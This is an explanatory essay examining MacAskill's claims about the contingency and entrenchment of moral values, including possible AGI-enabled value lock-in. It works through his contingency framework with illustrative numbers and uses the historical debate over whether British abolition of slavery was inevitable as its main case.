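# Are Moral Values Historically Contingent, and Could AI Fix Them in Place?

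## What does MacAskill claim about how moral values change?

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher at Oxford who helped found effective altruism, a research field and social movement concerned with finding the best ways to help others. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He argues that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive today can make their lives go better.

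The last step leads into the history of morals. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin when the book came out, MacAskill named two ways of affecting the long-term future. People can prevent extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and they can help better values and ideas to guide whatever society exists later. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it would clearly have lasting effects. It is harder to see how changing values would. A campaign today will matter in ten thousand years only if the values it changes stay changed and would not have changed in the same direction anyway. In chapters 2 to 4, MacAskill tries to show that both conditions can hold.

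### The argument of chapters 2 to 4

In Chapter 2, MacAskill judges the long-run importance of an event by multiplying the average value that a state of affairs adds, how long it lasts, and how much it depended on the event, which he calls its contingency. The book gives *Jane Eyre* as an example of something very contingent, because nobody else would have written the novel if Charlotte Brontë had not. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives the formal version of this method.

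In chapter 3 MacAskill argues that moral values are often contingent too. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without the people who fought for it. He draws on a theory of cultural evolution, in which attitudes behave somewhat like inherited traits. They vary, people pass them on to children and peers, and those that suit the environment spread further. This process can have more than one stable outcome. Two societies may hold opposite views about eating animals and both do well, so cultural fitness does not determine which view prevails, although the moral difference may be large. Even when there is only one stable outcome, a society can take so long to reach it that what people do in the meantime matters a good deal.

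MacAskill thinks moral values are more contingent than economic and technological progress. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Will MacAskill*, that such progress is hardly contingent at all in the long run, because the incentives are so strong. If a thousand societies stand still and one grows, he argued, that one eventually makes up the whole economy. He also thinks that if Norman Borlaug, the agronomist of the Green Revolution, had never lived, others would have made similar advances in farming soon afterwards. MacAskill told Wiblin that he had looked for cases where a worse technical standard became permanent and found almost none. He reasoned that someone who had to type for a million years would eventually set up the best keyboard. He sees no comparably strong pull on moral values, though he thinks good arguments do move people weakly towards better moral views.

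Chapter 4 concerns how long values last. Confucianism was one of several rival schools in ancient China until the Han dynasty adopted it, and it then stayed influential for more than a thousand years. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) restates the point in *Book Review*, writing that if another philosopher had fought a little harder around 100 BC, the next two thousand years of Chinese history might have looked totally different. MacAskill's general explanation is that "the predominant culture tends to entrench itself", as quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (2022) in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. A culture gains ground by conquest, by attracting immigrants, by coping better with a new environment or by having more children. If one set of values came to dominate the whole world, it would face much less pressure to change.

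Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do about as wide a range of tasks as a human being. Because software does not age and people can copy it exactly, a ruling group with such systems could keep its ideology going for as long as civilisation lasts, with no ageing leaders to replace and no rivals to fear. MacAskill calls this outcome value lock-in, a term that some writers use more strictly than others. He told Patel that he did not think this kind of control very likely within the century, but that it was seriously possible, at "10% or something". He returned to the idea in "Persistent Path-Dependence", an essay in the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

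### Values, plasticity, rigidity and entrenchment

Values here are what a person or a society treats as good, permissible or owed to others, as shown in norms, laws and conduct. They are plastic when people can change them with comparatively little effort, and rigid when the same effort changes them much less or not at all. These terms describe how easily values can be changed, not how fast they are changing. If a society's morals have stayed the same for a century, they may be rigid, or hardly anyone may have tried to change them.

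People entrench a value system when they make it harder to replace, for instance by teaching it to every child, writing it into a constitution or punishing dissent. Values could also become rigid because every rival had died out, even if nobody had tried to defend them.

The definition of values covers norms, laws and conduct, which can differ from one another. Following his fellow historian Christopher Brown, Matthew Wyman-McCarthy (2023) says in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons sensed on some level that slavery and the slave trade were wrong, but did not act on that feeling. If he is right, the moral change of the 1780s was to a considerable extent a change in people's willingness to act on a belief they already half held. Wyman-McCarthy also distinguishes abolitionism from the ending of slavery. The movement was made up largely of white Britons,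 but enslaved and formerly enslaved people in the Americas played a prominent part in ending slavery, so explaining the movement is not enough to explain how slavery ended.

Laws can also change before conduct does. In a note in his book, MacAskill puts the number of people in forced labour or forced marriage at 40.3 million, about half a percent of the world's population, long after governments had abolished slavery. That share is far smaller than in the late eighteenth century, when three quarters of humanity lived under some form of bondage. Opinion can also change while the law stays the same. In polls, a majority of Americans say they would rather not choose their president through the electoral college, but the constitutional rule remains in force. Whether values appear to have changed may therefore depend on whether one looks at opinion, law or how many people are actually free.

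The difference matters for MacAskill's hopes because, as Wyman-McCarthy reads him, he mostly wants people to stop doing things they already sense are wrong, such as eating factory-farmed meat, and is less interested in giving them new values. That would primarily be a change in conduct.

### Four separate claims

The argument so far contains several claims that can be true or false independently of one another. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, finds three contentious ones: that society is relatively plastic at present, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" (p. 43). He notes that MacAskill takes a special interest in the lock-in of values. A slightly different division keeps the history apart from the forecast:

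- The contingency claim: important moral changes in the past could easily have failed to happen, or could have gone another way.
- The plasticity claim: values today are still comparatively easy to change.
- The hardening claim: values and institutions tend to be plastic early on and rigid later.
- The AGI claim: advanced AI could bring the present plastic period to an end.

MacAskill often makes two of these claims together. When Patel asked him why the present should count as a moment of plasticity, he first said that the world is now connected, so people with diverse moral views can argue with one another and any of many views might win. He also said that the period "could plausibly come to an end" through a global culture or government that prefers conformity and has AI to enforce it. Only the first is a reason to think values are plastic now. The second is the AGI claim, which is separate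 because values could be very plastic today and stay so indefinitely.

MacAskill also argues from economic growth that the present is unusual. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size in ten thousand years, but there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. Growth near the modern rate must therefore be a short episode in a history that could be very long. Extending this argument to morals requires another premise, that values will settle down when the economy does. Alexander raises this step tentatively, asking whether the norms people establish during the burst of growth might shape the long stagnant period after it.

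Some of the four claims could be true while others are false. A historian might hold that values are contingent, because the British campaign against the slave trade was a lucky accident, but that they are no longer plastic, because mass schooling and the modern state have since made them very hard to change. Values might also be plastic without being contingent. People might be easy to persuade, but every society that grew rich might still end up persuaded of the same things, in which case a reformer would only make the change happen sooner.

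The hardening claim might hold for single institutions but not for civilisation as a whole. The examples MacAskill gave Patel were the Christian church and the Constitution of the United States, which took about four months to write. He spoke of moments of plasticity "during the formation of a new institution", but people keep founding institutions, and each new one may open another such moment. The AGI claim does not depend on any pattern in history. Software that people can copy without error would be a new cause of hardening even if no value system had ever hardened before. It is also possible that every church and constitution hardens with age but that AGI never has that effect on values.

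### History as cooling glass

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, the second of three main metaphors in the book. For now people can shape society into many different forms, but sooner or later it may harden and be "much harder to change" (p. 6, as Schliesser quotes it). The result could be beautiful or deformed. The glass could also shatter while it is hot, which presumably stands for extinction or collapse.

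The metaphor of molten glass assumes that values are contingent, because molten glass has no shape that it would take regardless of who blew it. It also suggests that values harden on their own, as glass does when it cools. But on MacAskill's fuller account, values become rigid because their holders entrench them or because rival values disappear, and each of these processes needs its own historical explanation. The review in Prospect describes the molten state as one in which competing moral worldviews are still struggling for supremacy. That description fits chapter 4 well, since cooling would then mean the end of competition.

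In the metaphor, humanity is a single piece of glass, but for most of the past it was more like many separate pieces, each at its own temperature. MacAskill himself observes that the Roman Empire and Han China each held up to 30 percent of the world's people and barely knew of each other. A single piece better fits the connected present, or a future under a single government. Real glass can also be melted again. The phrase "much harder to change" allows for that, although a reader who has only the metaphor in mind will probably assume that values can be set only once.

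The passage doesn't say when the cooling will happen. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) takes MacAskill to mean that civilisation will "soon" set. The urgency comes almost entirely from what MacAskill says about AGI.

In chapter 1 he also illustrates this idea by comparing civilisation to a giant ball rolling quickly over rugged ground, which will lose momentum and come to rest at the bottom of some valley. This image is closer to the theory of cultural evolution. The landscape limits where the ball can stop, so a small push may decide between a few stable outcomes but cannot produce any other. A hard enough push could presumably move the ball again once it has stopped.

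MacAskill does not recommend fixing today's values in place. He told Patel that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He takes this as a warning against assuming that present Western values are right. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, the philosopher Joshua Stein describes the aim as keeping the glass fluid, so that later and perhaps wiser generations can still reshape it.

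### Which claims the conclusion depends on

MacAskill concludes that people alive now have an unusual chance to affect which values guide a very long future. If values are contingent but never become fixed, a reformer can bring about a change that would not have happened otherwise, but later reformers can undo it, so early influence fades. For example, if every century brought a one-in-ten chance of reversal, a new norm would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting a thousand years without a break, and less than one chance in thirty thousand of lasting ten thousand.

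If values harden but are not contingent, societies settle into the same morality whoever campaigned for what, and it stays fixed because nothing disturbs it. Nobody could have influenced the outcome, except perhaps its date. If values are contingent but hardened some time ago, earlier people such as the Han emperors had the influence, and those alive today have come too late. So MacAskill also has to maintain that values are plastic now.

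MacAskill's argument relies on the AGI claim to show that values could stay fixed for a very long time and that this could happen soon. The hardening that historians can observe would make values persist for centuries or perhaps a few millennia. Even a thousand years of Confucianism is short by the standards of a book subtitled "A million-year view". Such hardening would also give no particular reason to expect the plastic period to end this century.

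The contingency and hardening claims are about the past, while MacAskill's conclusion is about the future, so the conclusion could be true even if both claims were false. Abolition might have been inevitable and the next great moral change might still be open. But MacAskill would then lose his main evidence that a small group can redirect values, and would have to rely on the theory of cultural evolution and on forecasts about AI. Even conclusive proof that abolition was an accident would not show that anyone can influence values for a million years.

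## What does it mean to call a moral change contingent?

MacAskill asks whether the abolition of slavery was more like the use of electricity, which was more or less bound to spread once people had the idea, or the wearing of neckties, which became nearly universal but could easily not have. In *What We Owe the Future*, he defines a state of affairs as contingent to the extent that it depends on "a small number of specific actions". Without those actions, a very contingent state of affairs would not have come about for a very long time, if ever.

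The first part concerns how few actions the outcome depended on, and the second concerns how much later it would have happened without them, if it happened at all. One change might depend on a single person's decision but have happened ten years later anyway, while another might depend on a war between empires and never have happened without it. The formal version of the framework keeps only the second part.

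### Contingency as a share of time

MacAskill and colleagues start with some feature of the world, such as the absence of legal slavery, and some event that may have helped to bring it about. T is how long the feature lasts, given the event, and V is the total value it contributes. ΔT and ΔV are the differences that the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The three factors are then:

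- Significance: Sig = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence: Per = T
- Contingency: Con = ΔT / T

The product of significance, persistence and contingency (Con) is ΔV, the value that the event added. Con is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it is present only in the second and third periods. With the event, it is present in all four, so persistence is 4. Contingency is 1/2, because two of the four periods depend on the event. Significance is 4.5, the average of the values in those two periods, 1 and 8. The product of the three factors is 9. MacAskill and colleagues point out that adding 1 and 8 gives the same answer directly. They propose the three factors to help with estimation,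 since even rough guesses may be informative when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

The definition works best when the event simply adds time. Suppose abolition would last ten thousand years whenever it began. Delaying it by a century would leave T unchanged, so Con would be 0, even though millions more people would have lived in slavery during that century. A delay reduces T only if the feature ends on the same date in both histories. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob 2022), a post that explains the framework with charts, assumes that each improvement lasts until the end of humanity and that this date stays fixed.

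When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues replace T with its expected value ET, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Contingency becomes Con = ΔET / ET. They warn that this can differ greatly from the expected value of ΔT / T. Suppose there is an even chance that abolition lasts only 100 years and depended entirely on the campaign, or that it lasts 10,000 years and would have come 100 years later without the campaign. ΔT / T is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so its average is about 0.5. But ΔET is 100 years and ET is 5,050 years, so Con is about 0.02. Con is much lower because nearly all the expected years of freedom come from the second case, in which the campaign accounts for only 1% of them.

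### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that abolition lasts 10,000 years, and that without the British antislavery movement it would have come 100 years later. Then ΔT is 100 years and

Con = 100 / 10,000 = 0.01.

Now add a 20 percent chance that without the movement abolition would never have come. In that case the movement is responsible for all 10,000 years, so

Con = (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10,000) / 10,000 = 0.208.

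Contingency has gone up about twentyfold. Of the 2,080 expected years that the movement now adds, 2,000 come from the one-in-five chance of "never" and only 80 from the delay. Other invented values show how little the delay matters by comparison:

| Delay, if abolition comes anyway | Chance that it never comes | Con |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 years | 1% | 0.02 |
| 100 years | 20% | 0.208 |
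| 200 years | 20% | 0.216 |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.406 |
| 2,000 years | 0 | 0.2 |

A historian who proved that the delay would have been two centuries rather than one would have learned something important about the modern world, but Con would rise only from 0.208 to 0.216. Doubling the chance of "never" would nearly double Con. So over a horizon like this, evidence about timing alone cannot establish high contingency unless the delay runs to thousands of years. MacAskill suggests that abolition might be contingent on the scale of centuries or even millennia. But evidence that slavery would have lasted another two thousand years would probably also bear on whether it would have ended at all.

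MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative framework that treats the probability that the feature exists as a separate factor. In the example, the movement raises that probability from 0.8 to 1, and raises the duration of abolition, if it comes, from 9,900 years to 10,000. Separating the two makes it clearer which is more uncertain. Historians can say something about a delay of decades by looking at how strong slavery was in 1800 or 1850, but the probability is far harder to estimate. Jakob raises the same difficulty about the framework in general. Outcomes with a probability of perhaps 1 to 5 percent may dominate the calculation if they have a hundred times the impact of the likely ones, and good data on them are much harder to get.

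Con also depends on how long the change lasts. If abolition lasts only 500 years, the same delay of 100 years gives a contingency of 0.2 instead of 0.01, although nothing about the eighteenth century has changed. The delay matters even when Con is low, because the movement still spares the world a hundred years of slavery, which would have affected several generations. Historians who call abolition contingent usually mean that it did not have to happen when it did, and that could well be true of a change that scores 0.01.

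### Timing, form and final outcome

A moral change can be contingent in whether it happens at all, when it happens, or what form it takes. For example, *Branching Paths and Alternate Histories*, a Patheos blog post, argues that without the Civil War, American slavery would still have ended a decade or two later. On that view, the end of slavery was not contingent, and its timing was only slightly so. Its form was very contingent, because a later, peaceful end would have avoided an immense loss of life and perhaps also the hatreds that damaged race relations in the South for the next century. The blogger admits that he can neither prove nor test this.

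Con as defined above measures only how long a feature lasts, so it misses differences of form unless the feature's description includes them. For example, Parliament compensated slave-owners when it abolished slavery. "Abolition" and "abolition with compensation for the owners" are two features, and the second might be much more contingent. Likewise, if Charlotte Brontë had not written *Jane Eyre*, someone else would presumably still have written a successful novel about a governess. The alternative framework defines contingency as ΔV / V, the share of the value that depends on the event, which does reflect changes of form that make the result better or worse.

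In *Historical Necessity*, Northcott (2026) defines necessity by causal sensitivity, roughly how much the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. He concludes that necessity is always relative and belongs to historical explanations, not to history itself. If so, we can't answer "was abolition inevitable?" until we specify which version of abolition we mean and which causes may vary.

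Philosophers of science have similarly argued over whether physics could have turned out differently. Ian Hacking, who named the two sides contingentists and inevitabilists, invited readers to rate themselves from one to five. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, objects that the two sides disagree about which parts of science could have been different and what those parts depend on, so their positions don't fall on one scale. Even a firm inevitabilist accepts that if a discoverer had chosen another career, the same discovery might have come later by another route. Someone could also believe that the date of abolition depended on a few Londoners but that slavery was bound to end. Con puts every case on a single scale, but only after one has chosen the feature and the event.

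### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. *Pikaia*, possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates, survived the extinctions of that time. Gould thought its survival was a matter of luck, and that humans might not exist if it had died out.

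In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty separates two ideas in this thought experiment. The first, unpredictability, is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so the starting point is not enough to determine what follows. The second, causal dependence, is that different starting points lead to different outcomes, so what happened earlier was necessary, or close to it. The final position of a marble at the bottom of a bowl lacks this second kind of dependence, because the marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and its position carries no trace of where it began. Whales, by contrast, have lost their legs, as one might expect of animals that swim, but still carry small remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors. Beatty combines the two ideas by calling a sequence contingent when earlier states were necessary for the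 outcome but not enough to bring it about.

Testing the two ideas on abolition would require different experiments. Suppose one could rerun British history many times from 1783, the end of the American war, without changing anything. If an antislavery movement formed in only half the reruns, its formation would be unpredictable in Beatty's sense. Suppose instead that the movement formed in every rerun from 1783, but in none where Britain had kept its American colonies. Its formation would then depend causally on the war, but would not be unpredictable from 1783 onwards.

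Con compares a history that contains an event with one that does not, so it measures how much an outcome depends on the event but not how likely the event was. If the British movement was nearly certain to form, abolition could depend heavily on it and still have been nearly certain to happen. In the worked example, if the movement had a 99 percent chance of forming, the chance beforehand that abolition would never come was only 0.2 percent (1 percent × 20 percent), although Con is still 0.208. To show that abolition was something like an accident, MacAskill must establish both that it depended on the campaign and that the campaign might well not have happened.

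In a later post, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty makes a related objection to thought experiments that change the starting point by hand. Rewinding to the extinctions and deleting *Pikaia* shows that its survival mattered, but not whether it survived by luck. Gould wanted to rewind to before the extinctions and see how often *Pikaia* survived. For abolition, this means rewinding to before the London committee first met, not just removing its members from history.

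None of this requires history to be random. *Historical contingency* proposes that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, which distinguishes contingency from chance. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* asks whether all or most of the possible paths lead to where people actually ended up, whether or not determinism is true. Martin also describes a weaker form of unpredictability, in which an outcome cannot be predicted from a specified set of causes. A historian who says that economic conditions could not determine the fate of slavery is making this kind of claim, which allows that politics and religion could have determined it completely.

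How far back the replay starts also matters. The biologist Richard Lenski and his collaborators have come about as close as anyone to a real replay, with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that began as identical clones and have evolved in identical conditions. All twelve had access to citrate, which *E. coli* could not use as food. As Beatty tells it, none had evolved the ability after 30,000 generations, but by 31,500 one had. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed ancestors of that population from before the change and let them evolve again. The ability arose repeatedly. By then the population had apparently acquired a history that made the step much easier. An outcome may therefore be improbable at the start and quite likely later on. Abolition could have been an open question in 1780 and close to settled by 1820, in which case two historians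 who seem to contradict each other may have started the replay at different dates.

### One person or rare conditions

MacAskill and the historian Christopher Brown both call British abolitionism contingent, but Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasizes the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasizes that of the activists' choices. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that the American Revolution created new conditions for the movement but did not cause it.

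If the conditions for abolition were rare but would have moved someone to act, then no single campaigner made much difference. Suppose that five groups were ready to start a campaign in the 1780s, and that any one of them would have been enough. Removing one group would have changed nothing, so each has a contingency of 0, but without all five, abolition might never have come. Conditions could instead have been favourable for a century, with only one unusual person thinking to use them. Abolition could easily have failed to happen in both cases, but only in the second could the absence of one person have prevented it.

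The event in the worked example was the whole British movement, which soon included local societies and petitions from all over the country, so it was much more than "a small number of specific actions". To credit the result to the few people who met in London, one also has to argue that nobody else would have started something similar within a few years.

*Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* argues that conclusions about evolution like Gould's depend on which process made life's history contingent, not just on the fact that life could have been different. MacAskill's conclusion about what reformers can achieve also depends on the source of the contingency. Abolition would be no less contingent if it had depended on the outcome of a war, but it would then teach reformers little, except perhaps to be ready when the next such moment arrives.

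### What evidence could settle it?

Nobody can observe a world without the British movement, but *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (2016) argues that claims about such worlds are objective and that evidence can confirm or disconfirm them. According to *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, biologists can get this evidence by running experiments like Lenski's or by looking for populations that evolved separately in similar surroundings. Historians can use only the second method.

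*Replaying Life's Tape* describes the standard natural case, a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet the same types recur on each, including a short-legged lizard suited to twigs and a long-legged one suited to trunks and the ground. Four separate histories produced much the same types, which suggests that the details of each history mattered less than the trees the lizards lived on. The equivalent for slavery would be a number of societies that grew rich without contact with one another. If nearly all of them had abolished slavery, a history in which abolition never happened would look improbable.

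A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace suggests roughly how many cases one would need. If an outcome has occurred in k of n independent trials, and one began with no idea of its probability, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Twenty abolitions in twenty isolated societies would give a 21/22 chance of abolition in the next, so the chance of failure would be less than 5 percent. One abolition in one society would give only 2/3. But the worked example depends on the probability of abolition without the British movement, so the relevant trials are societies that the movement did not reach. If there are none, the rule gives 1/2, which is just its starting assumption.

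Near misses, where a change almost failed, are a second kind of evidence. They mostly bear on when a change would have happened, because a defeated campaign can try again. They bear on whether it would ever have happened only if failure would also have prevented later attempts. The British abolition campaign lost momentum for a while during the conservative reaction to the French Revolution. Wyman-McCarthy credits its revival to persistent activists at home and to resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. The episode shows that the campaign could survive a serious setback once it existed, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if nobody in Britain had started one.

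Historians can also compare regions that had similar economies but differed in whether they had an antislavery movement. If slavery ended only where people campaigned against it, that would suggest the campaigns helped end it. But the regions may have differed in other ways too, and some of those differences may have produced both the campaign and the abolition. Comparing more similar regions helps only up to a point. Martin reports Hacking's worry that an inevitabilist can keep adding conditions until the claim becomes trivial, since nearly identical investigations will produce nearly identical results. For example, the claim that every rich, liberal society would have ended slavery is trivial unless a society can count as liberal while it still keeps slaves.

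In the case of abolition, the regions in all these comparisons affected one another. The British Navy suppressed slave trading by other nations for decades after 1833. Prospect's *Case for slavery reparations doesn't add up*, an opinion piece that gives Britain a good deal of credit, describes the use of imperial power against slavery from Brazil across Africa to Australasia. Societies that copied or coerced one another are not independent observations. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If a hundred countries abolished slavery under the influence of one campaign, they should count as closer to one case than to a hundred.

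Even the blogger's confident claim about the United States has this weakness. He writes that if American slavery had outlived Lincoln, it could not have survived Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister. He presumably means that pressure from an antislavery Britain would have ended it. That may be true of a world without the Civil War, but it doesn't apply to a world in which Britain never turned against slavery.

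We would expect to see a single wave of abolition if a lucky accident in London spread around the world, but also if slavery was failing everywhere and Britain was merely the first to end it. The wave is therefore not evidence that abolition was contingent. Some of the countries that followed Britain might have ended slavery on their own fifty or two hundred years later, but because of British pressure, we can't find out. To choose between the two explanations, historians have to study causes, asking what kept slavery profitable and politically secure, and whether anything besides the campaign was strong enough to end it.

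## Why do some historians think slavery might not have been abolished?

Christopher Brown, the Columbia University historian on whom MacAskill mainly relies, doubts that anything in the world of 1750 made abolition likely by 1850. He explained why in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In 1750 slavery was normal in most of the world and very profitable in the Americas, and no political movement opposed it. Several things had to happen before Parliament would act, and Brown thinks the least likely was that a movement would form.

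### Disapproval without a movement

Classical Greece and Rome depended on slaves. Vikings raided for them around the North Sea and the Mediterranean, and traders took captives across the Sahara from the earliest recorded times until the early twentieth century. Many people saw that slavery needed a defence. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature, and medieval Latin lawyers thought that slavery violated natural law but that human custom had established it.

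Enslaved people constantly tried to free themselves, but Brown finds no movement before the eighteenth century that aimed to abolish slavery everywhere. In sixteenth-century Spain, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans. Islamic revivals in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders. These efforts protected particular groups but did not challenge slavery itself. Brown also describes West African princes who had traded slaves, became slaves in the Americas, and resumed the trade as soon as they returned home.

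He explains the inaction with examples from his own life. He eats a lot of meat although he thinks it ethically indefensible, and on his way to the office that day he had walked past homeless people lying on warm grates, as he thinks most New Yorkers do. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, likewise find that unease about slavery was widespread in Britain, but no significant group pressed the government to act before the early 1780s.

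This long record is good evidence that moral unease alone does not end slavery, but weaker evidence about what would have happened after 1780. If cheap print or a growing urban middle class had by then made it much easier to organise a campaign, two thousand years of inaction would be a poor guide to how much longer the inaction would have lasted. Brown answers that the idea of natural rights, the factor usually proposed as new, was not new, since Europeans had held it for centuries without applying it to enslaved Africans. This is a good argument that the idea was not sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that organising had become easier.

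### From Quaker discipline to a public campaign

MacAskill begins the story with Benjamin Lay, a Quaker whose picture he keeps on his desk. Lay saw slavery firsthand in Barbados in the 1720s. As Wyman-McCarthy recounts, he then devoted himself to turning his fellow Quakers against it, often by staging dramatic scenes in which he denounced slave-owners to their faces. Most people who knew him found him exasperating.

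Quakers owned and traded slaves like their neighbours, but they had no priesthood and no fixed doctrine, so nobody could silence a critic like Lay by ruling his views unorthodox. The critics argued that slavery required violence, which Quaker pacifism forbade, and that it fed wealth and pride in a community that valued simplicity and humility. In the mid-1700s many Quakers also worried that they had become less devout than their grandparents. Giving up slaves became a way to show what being a Quaker meant, and in the 1760s and 1770s Quaker meetings began to expel members who refused.

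Where the Quakers lived mattered too. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10 percent of the population, and they did work that poorer whites also did. A Quaker there could question slavery without threatening the whole social order. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but its sugar planting depended on enslaved people. A few Quakers there objected to slaveholding, but others quickly silenced them. Quaker belief produced a lasting antislavery tradition in and around Pennsylvania but almost nothing in Barbados, so it cannot have been enough by itself.

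The Quakers' membership rule was still far from a campaign to change the law. When American Quakers asked the wealthy Quakers of London to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the Londoners refused because they wanted to avoid controversy. Anthony Benezet (1713–1784) did the most to spread the cause beyond the Quakers, sending pamphlets and books throughout the American colonies and England. Most antislavery writing of the next two decades followed his model.

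The colonists' quarrel with Parliament gave Benezet an opportunity. They appealed to natural rights, since the traditional rights of Englishmen came with a duty to obey Parliament, and Benezet asked why slaves did not have natural rights as well. British writers called the Americans hypocrites, and the Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown stresses that neither side intended to free anyone. But each had now described slavery as somebody's fault, when people had previously seen it as the way the world worked. In 1772 an English court ruled in the Somerset case that a slaveholder could not ship a slave out of the country. The public took this to mean that English law did not recognise slavery, which made it even easier to think of slavery as an American vice.

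The American war ended in 1783. On 22 May 1787, according to the journal Revolutionary History, twelve men met in a London bookshop and printing works and formed a committee against the slave trade. Brown thinks the most important figure in England was Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, who was the first to imagine a national public movement on the issue and worked at almost nothing else until 1807. Clarkson badly wanted to make a name for himself, and Brown doubts that anyone without such an ego would have attempted such a campaign. Within a few years there were local committees across the country, petitions to Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar.

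A chain like this can easily make the outcome look less likely than it was. If five steps each had an even chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent, but abolition would have been more likely than that if something else could have replaced a missing step. Brown himself mentions that, without the Quakers, an antislavery movement might have grown out of the increasing frustration of Methodists and other evangelicals with planters who kept their slaves from hearing the gospel or learning to read the Bible.

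### Why the loss of America mattered

Brown (2006), in *Moral Capital*, argues that the imperial crisis made it respectable in Britain to organise against slavery. In earlier decades, an opponent of slavery could look merely eccentric. After the defeat in America, some of the British elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire and wanted proof of their own moral worth, which opposing slavery could supply. "Moral capital" is, roughly, the credit that people or nations gain by taking such a stand.

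The antislavery cause was useful to several groups at once. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, Quakers wanted a firmer sense of who they were, and some early schemes for emancipation grew out of attempts to give London more control over its colonies. Brown told Asterisk that every abolitionist, except perhaps Benezet, had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them. He does not think this made them insincere, but it does mean the movement depended on conditions in which supporting abolition served many different ambitions.

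Brown thinks that if the thirteen colonies had stayed in the empire, politicians in London would have stayed quiet about slavery, because it benefited everyone with any influence. The colonists had reacted furiously to the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so they would probably have been angry about British rules on their slaves too. MacAskill adds that a united empire would have had a larger plantation lobby. Brown concedes that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding on its own.

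This explains very well why the movement arose in Britain in the 1780s. It is harder to say what would have happened if the moment had passed. Britain went through other wars and political crises in the next century, and one of them might have given reformers a similar opening. Brown accepts that nobody can know. When Wiblin asked him for the least bad argument that abolition was inevitable, he suggested that the American Revolution might have made it so, although he doesn't quite believe this. He does believe that after the Revolution nobody could go back to treating slavery as a fact of life for which no one was responsible.

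### The Acts of 1807 and 1833

Between 1791 and 1805 Parliament rejected several motions to abolish the slave trade. After William Pitt died in 1806, the new ministry included Lord Grenville, Charles James Fox and others who had long favoured abolition. The ministry had come to office for reasons unrelated to slavery and lasted about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members managed to do together. Parliament banned the trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and the whole British slave trade in 1807. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the historian Robin Blackburn adds two reasons of state: victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and politicians expected the United States to end its own slave imports in 1808 and did not want to leave the Americans the moral credit.

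Abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once the supply of captives stopped. When it did not, they pressed for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, then for milder treatment, then for gradual emancipation and finally for immediate emancipation. The planters had powerful friends in the Tory governments of the 1820s and drafted much of the regulation themselves. The Reform Act of 1832 broke their political power by widening the franchise, for reasons that again had little to do with slavery. The new Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. Former slaves had to serve an "apprenticeship", which ended with immediate emancipation in 1838.

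Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists owed their success to "luck in coalition-formation opportunities" more than to any national moral consensus. Their core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. Only about 3.5 percent of adults belonged to the three largest of these churches in 1807, and about 6 percent by the mid-1830s. But the two main parties were often so evenly matched that this minority could decide which governed, and in 1832 it gave the Whigs their winning margin.

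Luck of this kind probably affected the date more than the final result. Wiblin suggested to Brown that success looks much less contingent when a movement keeps trying until political conditions are favorable, and Brown agreed. An antislavery lobby campaigned in Britain for nearly fifty years from 1787, with wide public support even when it was losing in Parliament. Brown said that by contingency he really means that the movement was unlikely to form. Once it existed, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely.

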